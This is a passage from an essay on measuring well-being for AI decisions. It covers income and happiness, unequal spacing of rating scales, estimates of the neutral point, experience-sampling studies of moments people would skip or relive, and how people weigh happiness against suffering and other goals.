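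The reanalysis found that the rise in happiness with income flattened among the least happy people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, doubling an income below $100,000 was associated with about 1.3 more points on a 100-point scale, but doubling one above $100,000 was associated with only about 0.2. At the median, happiness kept rising at about the same rate above $100,000, and among the happiest people it rose faster. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may relieve many kinds of misery up to a point, and that the misery left after that comes from things money cannot fix, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

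That explanation is plausible, but the plateau itself is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the reanalysis took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that its method allowed happiness to jump suddenly at that income. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line, even for unhappy people. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also titled *Income and emotional well-being*, searched for the best-fitting threshold and found a plateau at $200,000 for everyone. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, refitted the same data with a line that could bend but not jump. In that fit, average happiness kept rising beyond $200,000, and the best-fitting bend moved to $500,000, an income that few people in the sample had. With the bend set at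 $200,000, only the least happy group still showed a plateau.

Most people's feelings probably keep improving as income rises past $75,000, and it seems nobody has reliably located a point at which they stop. Some evidence still suggests that income relates differently to feelings than to satisfaction. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness, and a German study with the same result. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, links economic growth to both better feelings and higher satisfaction, and suggests that crude measures of feeling may partly explain earlier weak results.

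All of these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Most of the evidence also compares different people at one time, so it cannot show how a raise would affect one person. In Killingsworth's data, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and momentary happiness. If control is what matters, an AI might do more for someone by helping them get predictable shifts than a slightly higher wage.

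An AI can decide who should get an extra $1,000 without knowing whether well-being plateaus at high incomes. On a logarithmic curve, the money raises well-being about ten times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $200,000. But that ratio assumes that every step on the happiness scale is the same size. If steps near the top represent larger improvements than steps near the bottom, well-being levels off less with income than the curve shows, and the ratio is lower.

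### How far apart are 6 and 7?

Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* tests that assumption directly. In April 2026, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the numbers along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant. The numbers started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's spacing from 0 (all steps are equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range).

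The average score was 0.17, and about 36% of respondents who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they wanted exactly equal steps. Three other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur reasonably call this mild. Even so, a score of 0.17 on an 11-point scale means that the standard deviation of the steps is about half the average step.

Suppose each one-point step from 0 to 5 is worth 1.5 units of satisfaction and each step from 5 to 10 is worth 0.5. This scale scores 0.167, which is an ordinary amount of distortion. An AI can raise either Mara from 3 to 4 or Tom from 7 to 9.

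| | Gain in points | Gain in units of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, from 3 to 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tom, from 7 to 9 | 2 | 1.0 |

The raw ratings favour helping Tom, and the corrected ones favour helping Mara. Both versions agree that each of them would be better off.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same pattern in replications of more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, most of them about well-being and the rest about subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their directions. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it on almost any reasonable reading of the scale, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies substantially with the assumed spacing between the scale's points. An AI should therefore treat any exchange rate between two kinds of help as a wide range.

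In comparisons of large groups, some of the errors cancel out, because differences in how people space the numbers are mostly unrelated to their age, sex or other characteristics. The errors don't cancel out this way when an AI compares two users. The AI could ask both of them to do the slider exercise, but that would show only how each person spaces their own numbers, not whether Mara's 3 and Tom's 3 stand for the same level of satisfaction.

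### When the same number means different things

Fabian gives an example of how differences in scale use could mislead policy. Introverts report lower life satisfaction than extroverts on average. If the whole difference came from introverts preferring lower numbers, turning every introvert into an extrovert would raise the average score without making anyone better off. In that case, an AI that directed help to the lowest scorers would favour introverts for no good reason. If part of the difference is real, correcting all of it would be equally wrong, and the ratings alone are not enough to work out how large that part is.

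Comparisons between countries have this problem on a larger scale. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compares three international surveys. In the Gallup World Poll, country rankings based on life satisfaction and on the ladder had a correlation of .92. In the Global Flourishing Study, which covers 22 countries, the correlation was only .59, although the same people answered both questions. Egypt ranked near the top for satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder.

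Country rankings disagree even when surveys ask the same question, so differences between the two questions cannot be the whole explanation. Life-satisfaction rankings from the World Values Survey and the Gallup poll correlated at .69, and African countries scored 1.8 points higher on average in the World Values Survey. The paper considers differences in wording, translation, question order and timing, but finds that no simple explanation based on any of them fits all the results. A charity's AI that sent money to the countries with the lowest averages could choose quite different countries depending on which survey it used. The relationships between life circumstances and ratings appear more stable than the rankings, so it would be safer for the AI to ask what improves ratings within a country than to treat a rating of 5 in one country as equal to a 5 in another.

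Even for one person, the points on a scale may change in meaning over time, which is called scale norming. Fabian's main example is a study of Tongans who applied for New Zealand visas, which the government allocates by lottery. A few years later, the winners had higher real incomes than the losers, but they placed themselves no higher on a ladder running from poorest to richest. When the researchers asked the winners where they had stood in Tonga, they put their old lives 0.75 steps lower on average. They apparently thought they had moved up, but the ladder now covered a wider range of wealth in their minds.

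Scale norming is different from adaptation, in which people get used to a change. Someone with a scarred arm may feel embarrassed at first and later stop minding, and a rating that falls and then recovers accurately tracks this. With scale norming, a person's satisfaction stays higher after an improvement, but their rating returns to where it was. This may be especially common near the top of the scale. A person who rates their life 8 and expects it to keep improving may want to leave room for higher ratings, and so give 8 again the next year even though their life is better.

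If someone still rates their life an 8 after an AI has spent a year trying to help them, the AI may have achieved nothing, or the person may now expect more from life. When people say their lives have improved but their ratings haven't changed, many researchers instead blame bad memory, since people may wrongly remember the past as worse than it was. Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make memory errors an unlikely explanation, and many respondents still said their lives were improving while giving the same rating from year to year.

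One remedy is to ask users to rate their life now, rate last year on the scale they use today, and say whether life has got better. If someone answered 7 last year and 7 now, but now rates last year as 5, the estimated gain is between 0 and 2 points. It would be nearer 0 if the difference comes from faulty memory, and nearer 2 if it comes from scale norming. An AI that had kept momentary reports from both years could check them for further evidence, although they would help only with changes that affected how the person felt.

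## Where good outweighs bad: evidence on the zero point

An AI can compare a user's well-being ratings for two different years without knowing the zero point. It needs the zero point when its options affect how long people live, because it then has to compare living another year with not living it.

A pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute illustrates the problem by comparing two programmes. One raises the life satisfaction of 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year. The other leaves their satisfaction at 6 but gives each of them an extra year of life. The benefits can be measured in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. The neutral point, N, is the level at which life is neither good nor bad for the person. The first programme is worth 200 WELLBYs whatever N is. The second is worth 100 × (6 − N), which is 600 if N is 0 and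 100 if N is 5. The programmes tie at N = 4, so an AI that could fund only one would need to know whether N is above or below 4.

The neutral point makes a bigger difference when an intervention adds more years of life. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) consider someone who will live another 30 years at 7 out of 10 if an intervention saves their life. The same 30 years are worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

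### Eight estimates of the neutral point

Dupret and Plant collected the surveys that have asked people where the neutral point is. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the 30-year example.

| What the survey asked about | Neutral point | People asked | WELLBYs from 30 years at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 193 |
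| The level at which life stops being worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 172 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK | 150 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 138 |
| The level at which people prefer being alive to being dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 135 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 134 |
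| Being as satisfied as dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK | 51 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | 29 |

The eight estimates average 2.82, but that average is not an answer to any of the questions in the table. Two of the questions are about being as satisfied as dissatisfied and about what is acceptable, not about whether life is better than death or non-existence. Without them, the average falls to 1.87, close to the 2 cited in British government guidance. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on the study behind that 2, because it is small and nobody can obtain the paper.

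Averages can also hide deep disagreement. The *End Notes* to philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* describe problems with a survey of 70 people about the neutral point. About half gave answers implying that no life on the scale is worse than neutral, while a significant minority treated a life at 0 as infinitely bad. Some had evidently misunderstood the question. MacAskill attributes the survey to the British researchers, but its sample size matches that of the survey in Ghana and Kenya. If they are the same survey, the 0.56 in the table averages two incompatible views and represents neither.

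### Dissatisfied, but glad to be alive

The Happier Lives Institute's pilot gives the clearest evidence that wording matters, because the same people answered two differently worded questions about the zero point. All 128 participants said where on the scale they would put themselves if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. Nearly 70% chose 5, and the average was 5.30. The Institute also asked 79 of them at what level life would no longer be worth living for them, ignoring effects on other people. Almost half chose 0, another fifth chose 1, and the average was 1.26.

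Someone at 3 is therefore dissatisfied on balance, but most of these participants would still consider such a life worth living. The simplest explanation is that they care about things other than satisfaction. A person can be disappointed with their career and marriage and still enjoy most days, and the weak correlations that Kahneman and Deaton found between life ratings and daily feelings suggest that this is common. Life satisfaction theorists could explain the gap differently. Part of their theory's appeal is that it lets people decide what makes their lives go well, so perhaps people may also decide where a life stops being worth living. Hedonists cannot give this explanation, because on their theory a life with more unhappiness than happiness is bad for the person, whatever the person thinks of it.

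The participants' answers may also be unreliable. They spent a median of 12.5 seconds on the question about a life worth living. They may have pictured a bad year rather than a lifetime at that level, been unable to stop thinking about their families, or felt that it was wrong to call any life not worth living. In an earlier trial run with 24 people, many gave answers that made no sense, and the Institute had to simplify the questions.

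Fear of death is another reason to distrust the low figure. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people have evolved an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to go on living. A reader quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten concludes that someone on the edge of suicide has probably been well below zero for a long time. If that is right, 1.26 measures how bad life has to get before people would give it up, and life stops being good for them somewhere higher. The scale introduces an error in the other direction. It did not allow answers below 0, so people who think that even a life at 0 is worth living had to choose 0 or decline to give a number.

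Theory does not settle where the neutral point is either. Dupret and Plant consider 5 a principled choice because, if well-being is satisfaction, someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has zero well-being. But many people rate their lives below 5, and an AI that used this figure would count saving their lives as a harm. Setting the neutral point at 0 avoids that result but implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. A number in between avoids both results, but no theory supports any particular number.

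Dupret and Plant suggest that different scales may have different neutral points. On a happiness scale where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy, a hedonist should put the neutral point at 5. A satisfaction rating of 2 could then be the level at which people expect their happiness and unhappiness to cancel out. This would reconcile the two answers in the pilot. Researchers could test it by sampling the feelings of people who rate their lives at 2. If those people felt good most of the time, a hedonist would have to place the neutral point for satisfaction below 2.

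### Moments people would live again

Another approach asks people whether they would choose to relive a particular moment, without using a numbered scale. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) describes an imaginary afterlife that contains no new experiences. Before dying, people choose moments from their lives, which then replay in random order for ever. Metzinger's group in Mainz tried this with advanced philosophy students, whose phones vibrated at ten random times a day for a week. Each time, the student decided whether to include the moment just before the vibration among the moments to be replayed.

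The students kept between 0 and 36 moments each. Metzinger reports the average as 11.8, or almost 31%. That percentage is probably a share of the signals they answered, which would be about 38 each, because 11.8 is only 17% of the 70 signals sent over the week (ten a day). In a second pilot, Metzinger left out the afterlife and asked, "Would you like to relive the very last conscious moment in this life?" The students said yes to just over 28% of moments.

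Metzinger presents these as exploratory pilots with an unrepresentative group. Even so, the low scores surprised all the participants, and many tried to explain them away. One objected that most moments are neither good nor bad. Metzinger treats such remarks as attempts to protect a flattering view of one's own life, but this one seems to be a good objection. A student has no reason to ask for a neutral moment again, so a refusal does not show that the moment was bad. Compare two imaginary students:

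| | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Would relive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 30% | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| Student B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

If all their feelings are equally strong, A's hedonic balance is clearly positive and B's is clearly negative, yet they give the same answers.

Students could also refuse moments they had enjoyed. If the moments already on someone's eternal playlist average +6, adding a pleasant moment at +2 lowers the average of what they will experience forever, so they would do better to leave it out. The second wording avoids this problem, but a joke or good news is still less enjoyable the second time. The pilots probably show that fewer than a third of the students' moments were good enough to want again, but they don't show how many were bad.

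### Moments people would skip

Asking people what they would skip comes closer to identifying bad moments. Matthew Killingsworth and two colleagues, Stewart and Greene, ran such a study. The study became known through MacAskill's book, and the researchers do not seem to have published it in a journal. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) repeats the book's description. The researchers contacted 8,500 people at random times and asked whether they would jump forward to the end of what they were doing, if this had no negative consequences. The activity would still get done, so someone making tea would suddenly find themselves drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours.

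An earlier version of this research is apparently part of Killingsworth's doctoral dissertation, *Happiness from the Bottom Up* (2012). It also found that people experienced roughly 40% of their time as negative. After weighing the positive episodes against the negative ones, Killingsworth concluded that life was, on balance, only moderately good.

Together, the reliving and skipping studies give a rough idea of how much of life is close to neutral. People would skip about 40% of their time and relive about 30%, which leaves about 30% that they would neither skip nor relive. We would expect people to answer "no" to both questions about neutral or mildly pleasant moments, because "no" leaves things as they are. The samples were very different, so the figures are only suggestive.

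Impatience could inflate the number of skips. In MacAskill's example, a passenger enjoying the drive to a theme park may want to skip it because the park will be even better, although skipping would only remove an enjoyable hour from their life. MacAskill gives two reasons to think that impatience does not explain the results. In a smaller study using day reconstruction, people looked back on the previous day, so they could no longer be impatient for what came next, and they would have skipped a similar amount of it. Happier people also skipped less. If people skipped whatever was worse than the next activity, happy and unhappy people should have skipped equally often.

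The day-reconstruction result is fairly convincing. The correlation with happiness shows that skipping is related to how good people's lives are, but not that people start skipping exactly where experience turns bad. If everyone skipped moments below a mildly pleasant +1, happier people would still skip less, and the skipped 40% would include a good deal of slightly good or neutral time.

The figure of 40% also does not mean that 40% of life is not worth living, as the blog's title has it. People who would skip the washing-up still want clean dishes. More importantly, counting hours ignores how good or bad they are. Suppose the hours people keep have an average intensity of p, the hours they skip have an average intensity of n, and displeasure has a weight of w against pleasure. Hedonic balance per waking hour is then

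B = 0.6p − w × 0.4n

which is positive as long as w × n is less than 1.5 times p. If the skipped hours are mostly dull and the others contain a lot of enjoyment, life is good by a wide margin. If the skipped hours are intensely unpleasant, it is bad. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the book, the researchers compared people's answers in various ways and found that about 12% of people would want to skip their entire lives.

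### Asking about a whole life

A few surveys ask people whether their lives contain more suffering or more happiness. Astral Codex Ten, citing the book, reports that 40% of Americans said more happiness, 16% said more suffering and 44% said the two were about even. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. Results in India were similar.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of them thought they had suffered more than they had been happy but did not wish they had never been born. This is the same gap as in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot. The large group who answered "about even" is harder to interpret. Their lives may be close to neutral, or they may have chosen the middle option because they had no idea how to add up several decades. Memory is also a poor guide, since people largely forget how long experiences lasted. In the study by Scharbert and colleagues,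 people also exaggerated their anxiety and stress much more than their happiness.

Other surveys cover only the previous day. In data that MacAskill cites, 74% of people reported more positive than negative feelings, and 18% reported the opposite. MacAskill gives this result little weight because the survey counted feelings regardless of their intensity. Smiling or laughing counted as one positive feeling and being depressed as one negative feeling, even though a laugh does not make up for a day of depression.

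Another approach combines life ratings with an estimated neutral point. About 5% of people worldwide rate their lives at 0 or 1 on the Cantril ladder, and another 5% at 2. If the neutral point is about 2, between 5% and 10% of people have lives that are neutral or worse. Astral Codex Ten considers this range alongside the 12% and 16% figures and concludes that roughly a tenth of people have lives that are bad on balance.

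The agreement between these figures depends on uncertain assumptions. The ladder gives a low figure only if the neutral point is near 2, and with a neutral point of 5 the share of bad lives would be several times higher. The direct survey's share depends on what the 44% meant by "about even". An AI could reasonably conclude that some people's lives are bad for them and that most people do not regard their own lives that way. It would have no good basis for telling a particular user that their life was net negative, and it would need far better evidence before treating that person's survival as a harm.

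### How bad the worst moments are

All of these figures would be misleading if a small share of experience were far more intense than the rest. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the strongest pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest and happen often enough to matter for policy. An ordinary 0-to-10 scale seems to allow a range of only about ten to one.

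Suppose someone is awake for 5,840 hours a year and feels mildly good, at +1, for nearly all of them. Fifty-eight hours at −100, about 1% of the total, would cancel out the rest. If the scale stopped at −10, those hours would be recorded as −10 and the year's total would be about +5,200. Experience sampling would have trouble correcting this error. At five alerts a day, about 18 a year would fall in those hours, and a person in agony is unlikely to answer them.

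To test the hypothesis, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked 97 adults to compare the most intense experiences they could remember with the second most intense. More than half said the top experience was at least twice as intense as the next. More than 85% described a bigger difference than their scores on a 0-to-10 scale implied. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution fitted the answers better than a narrow one. The researchers suggest that people use the scale fairly evenly up to about 8 and then squeeze a wide range of experience into the last few points. If so, the hypothesis is compatible with evidence that people space the numbers almost evenly in everyday use.

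This is tentative support at best. The survey measured only the step at the top of the scale, and getting from "twice as intense" to "100 times as intense" takes between five and six more doublings. Respondents were also comparing memories, and someone who calls childbirth ten times worse than a broken arm may be speaking figuratively. But the possibility that pain scales compress extreme pain is serious enough that an AI should not treat a 10 as twice a 5. It should probably also give high priority to preventing episodes of extreme pain, because the potential error is so large.

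The hypothesis applies to pleasure as well as pain, so a few hours of extraordinary joy could outweigh a year of mild discontent. This makes any total of well-being less certain in both directions, but does not by itself imply that life is worse than it seems.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Even if an AI measured every intensity correctly, it would need a weight between pleasure and displeasure. One way to look for it is to ask the public. In the first study of *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people. Some were told that everyone in this world was either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They gave the percentage of people who would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average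 answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other participants read about people who each had both kinds of experience, and on average said these people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

It would be a mistake to conclude that w is 3. Most people would presumably say that torture is more intense than falling in love, so even someone who gave equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering would want more lovers than victims. The answer combines two things:

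- Intensity is how strong a feeling is for the person who has it. This is a fact about the person, and better measurement could in principle reveal it.
- Moral weight is how much a unit of suffering counts against an equal unit of happiness. This is a value judgment, and two people who agree on every measurement can disagree about it.

Caviola and colleagues tried to separate them in a later study with 278 people. They described the happiness and suffering as mild and exactly equal in intensity, and said the people in this world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral overall. Participants who accepted all this still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy 60% of the time, which is about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and the 37% of participants who answered 50% or 51% gave happiness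 and suffering nearly equal weight.

The asymmetry therefore seems to be partly a moral judgment, and the ratio of 3 probably also reflects the intensity of torture. If the moral weight is 1.5 at every intensity, participants in the first study treated torture as about twice as intense as falling in love. An AI that measured torture as twice as intense and then applied a weight of 3 would count the difference in intensity twice.

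People in the skipping study would keep about 60% of their waking time, which is about the share of a life that these participants wanted to be happy. If kept and skipped hours are equally intense, the average life is clearly good when w is 1 but neutral when w is 1.5.

But there are strong reasons not to use these answers as a value for w. In another of the studies, Caviola and colleagues showed 356 people a scale from −100 to +100 and varied the intensity of happiness and suffering separately:

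| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |

The last row is hard to explain if participants were adding up feelings. Suppose extreme feelings are only ten times as intense as mild ones. Then w would have to be about 16 for participants to require 62% extremely happy people against 38% mildly unhappy people. But in the second row, participants accepted 18% extremely unhappy people for 82% mildly happy ones, which implies a w below 0.5, so no single weight fits both answers. Many participants may have felt that a good world should have a comfortable majority of happy people, and adjusted the percentage somewhat for intensity.

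The asymmetry also disappeared when 157 people judged the effect of adding one new person to a world of a million neutral people. They rated an extremely happy addition about as good as an extremely unhappy one was bad. But the asymmetry was much larger when people had to decide whether to act. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot by other researchers in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the smallest amount of pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800 minutes. Refusing to hurt someone for another person's benefit is a reasonable moral position, but it does not show that a minute of pain is 800 times as bad as a minute of pleasure is good.

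It is also unclear whose weighting should count. Imagine someone who is mildly happy 55% of the time and mildly unhappy 45% of the time, at equal intensity, and who thinks an hour of one cancels out an hour of the other. Their life is slightly good by their own standards but slightly bad by the average standard of Caviola and colleagues' participants. Caviola and colleagues point out that these judgments do not contradict each other, because someone can hold a moral view about suffering that the people affected do not share. For an AI trying to work out how well this person's life goes for them, their own weighting seems the better guide. The public's answers are more relevant to decisions that trade one person's suffering against another's happiness, where no single person's preference can settle the matter.

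### Is the world's balance negative?

In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (2022, updated 2026), Contestabile uses these ratios to argue that the world contains more suffering than happiness. He starts from the Gallup World Poll, in which the average rating on the Cantril ladder was 5.3 between 2005 and 2011 and 5.4 in the most recent period. With 5 as the neutral point and equal weights, the balance is slightly positive. Contestabile then takes 2 as a rough average of the ratios that Caviola and colleagues found, doubles the weight of every rating from 0 to 4, and gets a negative balance.

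The arithmetic is correct, and a minority of low ratings is enough to produce this result. Let S be the average distance below 5, counting everyone at 5 or above as zero. An average rating of 5.3 means that the points above 5 exceed the points below it by 0.3 per person. Doubling the points below 5 subtracts another S, so the balance turns negative whenever S is greater than 0.3. If one person in five rated their life at 3 and nobody else was below 5, S would be 0.4. Contestabile adds that polls probably miss many of the worst-off people, such as those who are homeless, displaced by war or severely ill, so the true balance may be lower than the measured one.

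The choice of weight is more doubtful. Contestabile interprets the ratios as measurements of experience because people gave similar answers about happy people in a population and happy moments in a life. That similarity shows only that people apply the same standard in both cases. The study with equal intensities is better evidence, and it suggests that a moral judgment explains at least part of the ratio. The ladder also asks people to rate their lives overall. Someone who answers 3 has presumably already weighed their bad experiences against their good ones, so giving the 3 extra weight may count their suffering twice. A moral view that prioritizes people who are badly off could still justify the extra weight, but the conclusion would then be about what matters morally, not about how much suffering there is.

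The choice of neutral point matters even more. MacAskill objects that ratings just below the midpoint do not represent lives dominated by suffering. Contestabile replies that people who give such ratings typically report considerable dissatisfaction and stress, and that anyone who excludes mildly negative lives should exclude mildly positive ones too. Here Contestabile assumes that the neutral point is 5. If it is 2, ratings of 3 and 4 are mildly positive, and counting them as positive is not arbitrary. Contestabile cites the 5.3 from the Happier Lives Institute's pilot as evidence that the neutral point may be even higher than 5, but 5.3 was the answer to the question about being satisfied or dissatisfied. The answer to the question about a life worth living was 1.26. With the poll's latest average of 5.4, a year of the average person's life is worth 0.1 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5.3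 and 4.1 if it is 1.26.

With a neutral point of 2, no plausible weight would make the balance negative. The average rating of 5.3 is 3.3 points above neutral. Only the 5% of people who answer 0 or 1 are below neutral, by at most two points, so S is at most 0.1. Suffering would have to count more than 30 times as much as happiness to reverse the result, compared with less than twice as much in the example with a neutral point of 5. Most of the dispute about whether the world's balance is positive therefore depends on what a rating of 3 or 4 means to the people who give it. An AI could learn more by asking them than by refining the weight.

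## Which measure people would choose for themselves

People's own choices might help settle which measure an AI should use. If someone regularly gives up pleasant days for a life they find more satisfying, that seems like a reason to put satisfaction first. Hardly anyone has a ready opinion about total utility, though, so researchers describe two concrete options. They ask which would make the person happier and which the person would choose, and look for cases where the answers differ.

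### More sleep or more money

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, used 13 such choices in surveys of 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults. One scenario offers two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours leave time for only about six hours of sleep.

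On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The table shows how much this varied. It leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness, and rounding affects some rows.

| First option or second option | Who answered | Answers agree | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |
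| More sleep or more income | National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college or selective one | Students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The mismatches nearly all run in one direction, whereas careless mistakes should run in both, as the mismatches for the fruit do. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. An AI that inferred welfare from job choices would therefore give pay more weight than people expect it to have in their happiness.

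The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in how strongly they favoured an option, the other aspects alone explained 21%, and everything together explained 41%. An extra point of predicted happiness moved the choice by 0.46 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Students would therefore tend to choose an option that was one point better for their own happiness over one that was one point better on all four of these other aspects (0.46 against 0.34).

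Happiness is therefore the best single guide to what these people would choose, but it is weaker for the decisions where advice would matter most. Benjamin and colleagues based several scenarios on decisions that students had listed as important, and happiness and choice agreed least in those scenarios.

In Denver, people chose against their predicted life satisfaction 11% of the time and against their predicted happiness 17% of the time, whether the happiness question was about life as a whole or a typical week. On this evidence, life satisfaction summarizes what people want slightly better than happiness does. None of the questions asked people to add up their feelings moment by moment, so they did not directly test total utility.

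All of these choices were imaginary, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The same team later studied students from 23 medical schools who were making real decisions about where to train. Even very well-informed people do not always put happiness first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

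### Comparing 126 things people want

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares happiness and life satisfaction with other aspects of well-being, using a list of 126 aspects selected from more than 2,000. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Participants first rated their level of each aspect over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes to two of them, such as a 2-point rise in financial security and a 6-point rise in happiness. If M is the value of one point and Δ is the size of the change, the model assumes that people pick aspect j over aspect k when

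M_j × Δ_j > M_k × Δ_k

Someone who finds a rise in financial security as attractive as a rise in happiness three times as large values a point of financial security three times as much as a point of happiness. The model allows for random error and gives less weight to people who answer inconsistently. The researchers scaled the results so that the average value across aspects of well-being is 1.

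A point of happiness or life satisfaction scored about 1.6 to 2. Aspects related to family, financial security and health typically scored between 5 and 20, while status and global public goods were near the bottom. The highest score was 67, for "Your children's health", counting only parents' answers. In an earlier ranking that Benjamin and colleagues presented at a conference, all the top ten aspects concerned family or other loved ones. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, in *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, put similar trade-offs to nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States. The 2025 paper cites this study as part of the evidence that people will sacrifice happiness for other things.

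The figure of 67 means only "far more than average". No question offered more than eight points of one aspect against one point of another, so a ratio that large depends partly on the statistical model. The broad ranking seems more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers measured aspects in standard deviations instead of points. They also had people judge whether someone might hide their desire for each aspect to look good. These judgments explained only 15% of the variation in value, although they might partly explain why status ranked low.

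People taking the survey had to assume that only one aspect changes and everything else stays the same, according to the instructions that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce in a 2026 web appendix. An extra point of life satisfaction therefore comes without better health, more money or a happier family, which are presumably much of what makes a satisfying life attractive. For this reason, the results don't show that happiness matters little. In a revised abstract, Benjamin and colleagues still put family, money and health first, but they also describe happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as important.

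A second problem is that the highest-scoring aspects are largely about other people. Parents who would give up a great deal of satisfaction for a small improvement in their child's health are probably expressing concern for the child, not making a claim about their own welfare. An AI that served the whole family would already count the child's health in the child's well-being, and adding it to the parents' scores at 67 times the usual rate would count much of it twice. Concern for others does not explain why financial security and people's own health also scored well above happiness.

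Values also varied a lot between individuals, but very little between men and women or between richer and poorer people, so an AI could infer little about someone's priorities from their demographic group. Their current circumstances would be more useful, because for many aspects of well-being, the people who had the least had the strongest desire for more.

An AI may be able to make a reasonable first guess at a user's decision utility without asking them hundreds of questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

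### The holiday nobody will remember

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman asks readers to imagine that at the end of their next holiday they will lose all their photographs and take a drug that erases all memory of the trip. He then asks whether they would still choose the same holiday and how much they would pay for it. The question is meant to separate the pleasure of experiencing a holiday from the pleasure of remembering it. Kahneman reports that some people would not go at all.

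Someone who cared only about total utility would also pay less for a holiday they would forget, because remembering a holiday is pleasant. Suppose a week away has 112 waking hours, each two points better than an hour at home, for a gain of 224 point-hours. If the traveller then thinks about it for ten minutes a week over ten years, and feels one point better while doing so, the memories add about 87 point-hours, or 28% of the total. Someone who cared only about total utility might therefore pay about a quarter less, but would not refuse to go unless the trip was barely more pleasant than staying at home.

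People who refuse may place great weight on memory, but the drug also takes away other things. A couple could no longer talk about the trip, and a parent would not know what a child was laughing about. Some people may dislike the idea of losing a week of their life.

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, ran a more controlled version using pain. They told 325 adults about an imaginary brain disease with two forms. One requires an hour of intensely painful treatment that the patient will remember from the next day, and the other requires ten hours that the patient will never remember. The treatments work equally well and carry the same health risks.

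Of the people who imagined the treatment was still to come, only 19 out of 163 (12%) preferred the ten forgotten hours. Others imagined that it was already over but that they did not yet know which treatment they had received. Among them, 27% preferred the ten hours when asked which patient they would rather be, and 41% did when asked what they hoped to hear from the nurse.

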